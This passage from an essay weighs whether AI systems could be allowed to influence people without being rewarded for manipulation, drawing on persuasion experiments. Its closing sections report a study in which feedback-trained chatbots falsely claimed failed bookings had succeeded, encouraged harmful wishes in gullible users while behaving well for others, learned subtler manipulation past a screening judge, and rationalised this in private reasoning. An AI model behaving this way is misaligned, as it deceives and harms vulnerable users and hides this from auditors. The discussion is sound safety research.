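However, a laboratory test measures the result, not the method. In the table of invented results for Sam, terrifying him gives the highest chance that he quits, 35 per cent, while honest coaching gives 30 per cent. An assistant that earns points only from the result of an accurate saliva test would therefore terrify him. The designer still needs a rule about methods, such as the reasoning test, and if that rule sometimes passes a frightening message, the assistant has an incentive to find one that passes.

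The other risk is teaching to the test. Traces of nicotine disappear from the body within days or a few weeks, so an assistant could concentrate on keeping Sam from smoking in the period before each sample. A nicotine test also can't tell cigarettes from nicotine patches, so the assistant might talk him out of using patches, which help many people quit. Similarly, a tutor could drill pupils in the kinds of question that usually come up and neglect everything else. Surprise tests, new kinds of question and a second measurement a year later would make this harder, but they cost money, and a system that has to wait a year for its reward learns slowly.

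Rewarding outside results also does not encourage changes that nobody can measure well, such as learning to appreciate opera or thinking carefully about what one owes one's parents. A school could add a questionnaire about curiosity to the exam, but then the tutor would gain by getting pupils to give the right answers. This reply works best for arithmetic and smoking, where people widely agree on the goal and there is a reasonable way to check whether someone has reached it.

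### Choosing the judge before the system starts

Designers can also fix the standard before the AI has any contact with the person. Everitt and colleagues propose a version of initial reward that uses a frozen model of someone's preferences. A recommender then earns points for the clicks the model predicts the original user would have made, not for the current user's clicks, so it gains nothing by making the user easier to please.

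The frozen model will contain errors, and a system that searches for the highest predicted score will tend to find them. If the model slightly overrates some videos and slightly underrates others, the overrated ones will be overrepresented at the top of its list. An optimiser finds manipulative methods that pass an imperfect test for the same reason. But this can happen without changing any user's opinions, so the harm is usually a poor recommendation rather than manipulation.

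The bigger problem is that the person can't change their mind. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer learns his preferences, and later loses interest by chance. A system that judges everything by his original preferences would convert him back, against his present wishes. Using only the original preferences protects people from gradual manipulation, but it also means the system keeps acting on any mistakes in those preferences.

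It may also be hard to find a time before recommenders influenced a person's preferences. A teenager who has used them since childhood has no preferences that formed without them. The designer can still judge a new system by the preferences the teenager had before it started, so that the system gains nothing by changing them, but those preferences may already reflect earlier manipulation.

Farquhar and colleagues discuss a less rigid proposal by Uesato and colleagues, decoupled approval, which bases the system's reward on a judgement about a different action from the one it took. An assistant might draft two messages to Sam in the same way, send him one and ask him to rate the other. If the message he received flattered him, he may rate more generously, but his rating applies to the other message. The assistant therefore can't use a message to win approval for that same message. The reward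 still depends on Sam's current views, but he has to rate coaching he hasn't experienced. That works for a clear suggestion but much less well for something like opera lessons, whose value he may discover only by taking them.

ParetoUD also stops a converted Bob from outvoting the original one, because it gives every possible version of the person a veto. Like the frozen model, it rules out changes that people don't want at the start but would be glad of later.

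### Limiting the damage

A designer who doubts that any test is accurate enough can cap the total amount of change, as Kanwal and Tran do with their influence budget. The cap applies whether or not the test correctly distinguishes good influence from bad. If the assistant finds one of the nine manipulative methods, it can move Bob only part of the way toward becoming a conspiracy theorist, and he may notice what is happening while he still objects to it.

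The cap doesn't change the incentive below the limit, though. George's recommender would still use all the change it is allowed to increase his interest in trading cards, and none to increase his interest in pottery, because trading cards would still bring in the most clicks. The cap also depends on someone being able to measure how far a person has changed, and on the most harmful changes being large by that measure. A small shift in how much a man trusts his doctor could do him more harm than a large shift in his taste in music.

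A cap rules out large beneficial changes, such as giving up cigarettes for good or earning a degree in medicine. A designer could set a higher cap for a course that a student has chosen than for a recommender that she barely thinks about. But the designer would then have to decide again which influence deserves special treatment, and any system that could get its influence into the favoured category would gain by doing so.

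These replies can be combined. An assistant could coach Sam only at his request, earn points from unannounced nicotine tests, and stay within a cap on how often it contacts him. Each measure covers some of the gaps in the others. The incentive to manipulate him wouldn't be zero, but it would be much weaker than under a reward for his approval. This seems a fair answer to the objection when the goal is clear and measurable. For broader kinds of influence, such as changing someone's moral outlook, allowing the influence without rewarding it is easier to defend, because nobody has a good outside measure on which to base a reward.

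### An incentive is not a prediction

The argument from the diagram is about objectives and doesn't establish what a trained system will do. Carey and colleagues write that people can predict behaviour from incentives only imperfectly, by assuming that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. A system may be too limited to find the manipulative method, or may never have tried it during training.

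The theorem also covers only one system making one decision. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes this as a limitation of existing work on incentives and suggests a way to extend the analysis to several agents and decisions. An assistant that talks to Sam every day makes thousands of decisions, and he adapts to it. Farquhar and colleagues deal with later decisions by assuming a policy for them and analysing one action at a time.

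A diagram can also be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues warn that diagrams of real settings are hard to draw because it's unclear how to divide the world into variables. If designers leave out an arrow from an assistant's tone of voice to its users' loyalty, they will find no path and conclude that there is no incentive. The absence of an incentive also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A language model learns from human writing, which includes plenty of flattery and pressure, and it may imitate these even when it has no incentive to.

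A system's chance of discovering manipulation depends on how training searches for methods. If training tried only 50 of the 1,000 methods, chosen at random, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of trying at least one of the nine manipulative methods that pass the test. If it tried 500, the chance would be over 99 per cent.

Real training usually makes small adjustments and keeps those that raise the score, rather than searching at random. If a little more flattery brings a little more approval, training can reach extreme flattery one step at a time, even if a random search would never have found it. A scheme that raises the score only once the system has carried out every step, such as isolating Sam from his friends over several months so that he relies on the assistant, is much harder to learn this way, because the early steps don't raise the score. Carroll's chatbot, which became harmful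 to a few users after training on thumbs-up ratings, shows that training can find at least the simpler kinds of manipulation.

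## What do experiments on AI persuasion show about the exceptions?

Whether an exception for good influence would bring back manipulation depends partly on how people respond when an AI tries to change their minds, which researchers have measured in tens of thousands of conversations. These experiments test an assumption behind two of the exceptions, that people's own reasoning or approval can separate good influence from bad. They can't show whether a system with an exception would manipulate people, because none of them trained a system with an exception for beliefs, endorsement or reasoning. In most of them, the researchers told a chatbot what to argue for.

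### Thirty-seven claims in a conversation

The reasoning test would most readily allow influence through facts and evidence, which also seem to be what makes chatbots persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after a conversation of about nine minutes, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Opinions moved 8.3 percentage points more than in the control group when the researchers told the models only to be as persuasive as they could, and 10.6 points more when they told the models to concentrate on facts and evidence. Some techniques from research on persuasion, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values,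 worked less well than simply telling the models to be persuasive.

Accuracy suffered, however, which makes that result less encouraging for the reasoning test. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 when given other instructions. The share of claims that were accurate was 62 per cent when it was told to use facts, down from 78 per cent otherwise. If we take 25 and 10 as round figures, the instruction to use facts exposed a listener to about twice as many accurate claims and more than four times as many inaccurate ones. The errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told another model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Errors may just be a by-product of making so many claims.

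*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

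The gap between the AI and the coached debaters closed only when the researchers made the AI's replies about as short and slow as a debater's. Normally it wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in under a second. Under the restrictions, it wrote roughly 55 words after a minute and a half, and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims statistically accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent.

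Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible reasons why the number of claims matters, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include an argument that the particular listener cares about. Or people may take the number of arguments itself as a sign that the case is strong. The first two could be true of a listener who is assessing reasons. The third is the problem of the voter with forty arguments, and it is plausible because 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation would mean about one every 23 seconds.

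Participants were also very poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). Inaccurate claims were linked as closely as accurate ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. Participants may still have reasoned well from false claims that they had no time to check. But because listeners can't be relied on to reject bad evidence, a reasoning test needs someone else to check it.

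Slowing the AI down is one possible remedy, since the slower AI was less persuasive and gave people more time to think. But this might also make the AI less useful. Participants rated the slower version about 12 points lower out of 100, both for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. It is unclear how much less they actually learned, because false claims also made people feel they had learned something.

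Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. For the later study, researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 rated their opinions five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who talked to the AI had also given an average of nearly 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than people who talked to professional fundraisers, but about four and a half months later neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers or unfamiliar chatbots. An assistant that someone uses every day could renew its influence before it faded, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest testing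 this in future work.

### Arguing for and against the same theories

Earlier trials showed that chatbots can weaken belief in conspiracy theories, but left open whether the method works only when the chatbot argues for the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the same kind of conversation. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The researchers corrected any false claims afterwards. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false.

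The table gives the results of the first three experiments, which all used versions of GPT-4o. Belief is on a scale from 0 to 100, and "false claims" are claims that an AI fact-checker scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy.

| Version of the model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief when it argued against | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
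| Standard | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at increasing belief in the theories as at reducing it. One participant was 49 per cent confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That confidence rose to 99 per cent after a conversation full of invented evidence, then fell to 10 per cent after a second conversation that corrected the first. The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Arguing against a theory also improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while arguing for one had little effect on the posts.

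So the form of the conversation doesn't make it safe. Participants got what looked like evidence and could ask questions and object, but many still ended up believing something false. Someone who read only the transcript would have to check the claims to tell whether the conversation was informative or misleading.

The third experiment comes closer than any other in these studies to testing an exception. Its instruction to be accurate, only a few lines long, resembles the rule that an AI may correct beliefs but not make them worse. The instruction cut the model's power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left its power to weaken them roughly the same. Costello and colleagues also report that a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote such theories.

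The experiment doesn't test the selection argument, though, because the instruction was part of the prompt and nobody trained the model to persuade people while obeying it. Even without such training, the rule didn't stop belief in mostly false theories from rising by 4.6 points. Some of that rise may come from the few false claims that remained, and the rest from true but one-sided facts, like those that led the man with back pain to agree to the wrong operation. The experiment can't separate these two causes.

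### Moral judgements moved in both directions

A fact-checker is much less help with moral views, so an exception for moral influence would have to rely more on the person's endorsement. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. In one case, a manager promoted a relative who was bad at her job. Each participant discussed four cases with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their rating, and four with a neutral chatbot. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

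Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later, among the 47 people who returned. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later, though only 26 people had cases of this kind. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations. Teng and colleagues describe the effects as growing over the two weeks, but the growth was small enough to be due to chance. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people give them a second time, so the changes might not have been due to persuasion. The researchers report that further analyses ruled this out.

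A second study is less open to that objection because its two chatbots argued from different principles. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas three times: alone, with a chatbot a week later, and alone again two weeks after that. One chatbot argued from deontology, the view that morality consists in following certain rules. The other argued from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. People who talked to the first chatbot relied more on rules afterward, and those who talked to the second gave more weight to consequences. Both shifts were still clear two weeks later, although the shift toward rules had weakened somewhat. Participants saw the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. In a second experiment, the shifts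 also affected how people judged social and political policies.

These results raise a problem for a test based on later approval. If people in both of Lyu and colleagues' groups were content with their new views, the test would approve both changes, even though whoever wrote the chatbot's instructions had decided which change each person got. Waiting two weeks before asking wouldn't help much, since people would still hold their new views.

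Requiring approval in advance works better. Participants in Teng and colleagues' study didn't know that a chatbot was trying to change their moral judgements, so they can't have agreed to it, and this test would have forbidden the influence. It would still have allowed someone to ask for the strongest case against their own view of nepotism. The drawback is that few people make such requests.

### Noticing the influence

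If people resisted influence once they noticed it, designers could make an exception safer by requiring the AI to be open about trying to influence them. The evidence on whether people do resist is mixed. Teng and colleagues concluded that their participants were unaware of the persuasion because they rated the two chatbots equally likeable and equally convincing. Those ratings are weak evidence, since a person can like a chatbot while knowing that it is arguing with them.

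In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) studied influence directly by having 240 Americans with investing experience rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4, and rank them again. The companies were real but anonymous, and a sensible investor could have defended any order. The researchers assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings, regardless of the participant's view, and told it to argue for that ranking as its own opinion. For half the participants, the AI also connected its arguments to personal details such as their job, age, income and values.

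With these personal arguments, 59 per cent of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35 per cent without them. Participants who received them could tell that the advice was tailored to them and felt more influenced (an average of 5.2 out of 7, compared with 4.5). Their ratings of the AI's correctness, intelligence and trustworthiness did not differ detectably from those of the other participants. Matching the AI's writing style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect on their decisions.

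People who started furthest from the AI's ranking doubted its advice the most, but they still moved furthest towards it. This is partly because someone who already agrees with the AI has no room to move closer.

Awareness may still give some protection. The researchers varied the personal arguments but didn't compare participants who noticed them with similar participants who didn't, so those who noticed might have moved even further if they hadn't. Participants also made only hypothetical choices, immediately after the conversation. In the 2025 political experiments, personalisation added only about 0.4 points to the AI's effect, so it may matter much more for some decisions than for others.

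Whether this influence was bad is also debatable. The AI was supposed to use only evidence that participants could already see, admit the strengths of companies it ranked lower, and remind people that the decision was theirs. Someone's age and income are also relevant to how they should invest. Any one conversation would probably pass a reasoning test. The problem is visible only across conversations, because the AI could use the same facts about a person's life to argue for any of the six rankings. Rahman and colleagues suggest letting users see an unpersonalised version of the argument beside the personalised one. Showing them the AI's best personalised argument for a different ranking might help even more.

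### Would participants' approval have caught the bad influence?

In the conspiracy experiments, participants tended to prefer the AI that misled them. Participants in the first experiment rated the arguments for the theories at 4.11 out of 5 and the arguments against them at 3.84. They also found the misleading AI more collaborative and felt that it gave them more new information. They thought the two AIs were about equally unbiased, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to the misleading one. Training a chatbot on these ratings would have rewarded it for promoting conspiracy theories.

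Costello and colleagues' explanation is that participants had picked theories they found partly believable, so an AI arguing against a theory contradicted them, while an AI arguing for it took their side. The same would probably be true of Bob after a few conspiracy videos, or of a smoker who would rather hear that it's fine to keep smoking.

The other studies found little difference in how participants rated the AI. Teng and colleagues' participants liked the persuasive chatbot about as much as the neutral one, and personal arguments barely changed Rahman's participants' opinion of the AI. A designer who looked only at these ratings could not have told that anyone had changed their mind.

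A defender of the endorsement test can fairly object that these ratings are of the conversation, and someone can enjoy a conversation but be dismayed to learn how it changed them. A proper test would tell people how the AI had influenced them and then ask whether they endorsed the change. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments come close to this. In the first experiment, the AI argued for a conspiracy theory with some participants. The researchers later told these people that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment, so it seems unlikely that many of them would have endorsed the original change.

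However, the correction was itself a conversation in which an AI argued against the theory. Such conversations lowered belief by about 12 points even among people who hadn't first heard the case for it. Part of the fall may therefore show only that people were persuaded by whichever AI they heard last. The correction also needed someone who knew which claims were false. That is possible for aircraft trails, but there was no agreed answer on the moral dilemmas or the drug companies. Researchers could still have told participants that the AI was arguing a position assigned in advance, and then asked whether they wanted to keep their new view.

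### When training selects for persuasion or approval

The 2025 political study went some way towards training a chatbot on what persuades real people, rather than only telling it to persuade them. The researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. For open-source models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, even though the researchers had not rewarded inaccuracy. The loss of accuracy was small, but the chatbot was choosing among few replies, all written under the same instructions.

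*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the simulated experiments behind Carroll's talk about the chatbot that trained on thumbs-up ratings. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on good and bad ratings of its conversations. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings, so the experiments put no real person at risk, but they also don't confirm that real people would respond as the simulated users did.

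The researchers set up four kinds of conversation in which bad behaviour could earn good ratings, and the model learned some in each:

- in therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted approval for things such as drug use or violence;
- when a booking failed, it sometimes claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip;
- when users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks;
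- on political questions, it agreed strongly with users however extreme their views were.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. The method reinforced whichever of the model's randomly varying replies got better ratings, without any clever search for ways to manipulate people. This supports the worry that training can reach manipulation in small steps. But the researchers had built the situations so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they describe the third situation as unrealistic because the simulated users had a good experience whenever they did the harmful thing.

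The therapy-like conversations also showed that the harm can be limited to very few people. In one version, only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement, and their background information suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to use these cues to identify them and encouraged their harmful wishes, while it gave nearly everyone else suitable advice. The average approval score would still look excellent. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would have about a 13 per cent chance of missing every vulnerable user, and one who read 20 would have about a 67 per cent chance. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and offensive language.

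A thumbs-up at the end of a conversation is a crude form of endorsement, and someone who relapsed might well withdraw it a month later. The result is therefore strongest as evidence against using immediate approval as a reward. It also suggests that a more careful endorsement test should examine the most easily influenced people separately, because their approval protects them least.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, although it improved the models' scores on safety tests. The other remedy, which works rather like an exception, used a second language model to judge the conversations and remove problematic ones from the training data, so that users' ratings could reward only what passed. This helped more, but in some cases the model learned subtler manipulation instead, as the selection argument predicts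 when a test is good but imperfect. The judge screened for problematic behaviour in general, not for whether a user had asked for a change or been given reasons for it. A judge that checked for one of those narrower conditions might do better or worse.

The researchers also let the trained models write out their reasoning privately before answering. Some of this reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation. More often, it justified whatever training had rewarded, even though the models hadn't written any reasoning during training. An auditor who searched it for a plan to exploit a vulnerable user might find only an argument that encouraging the user was kind.
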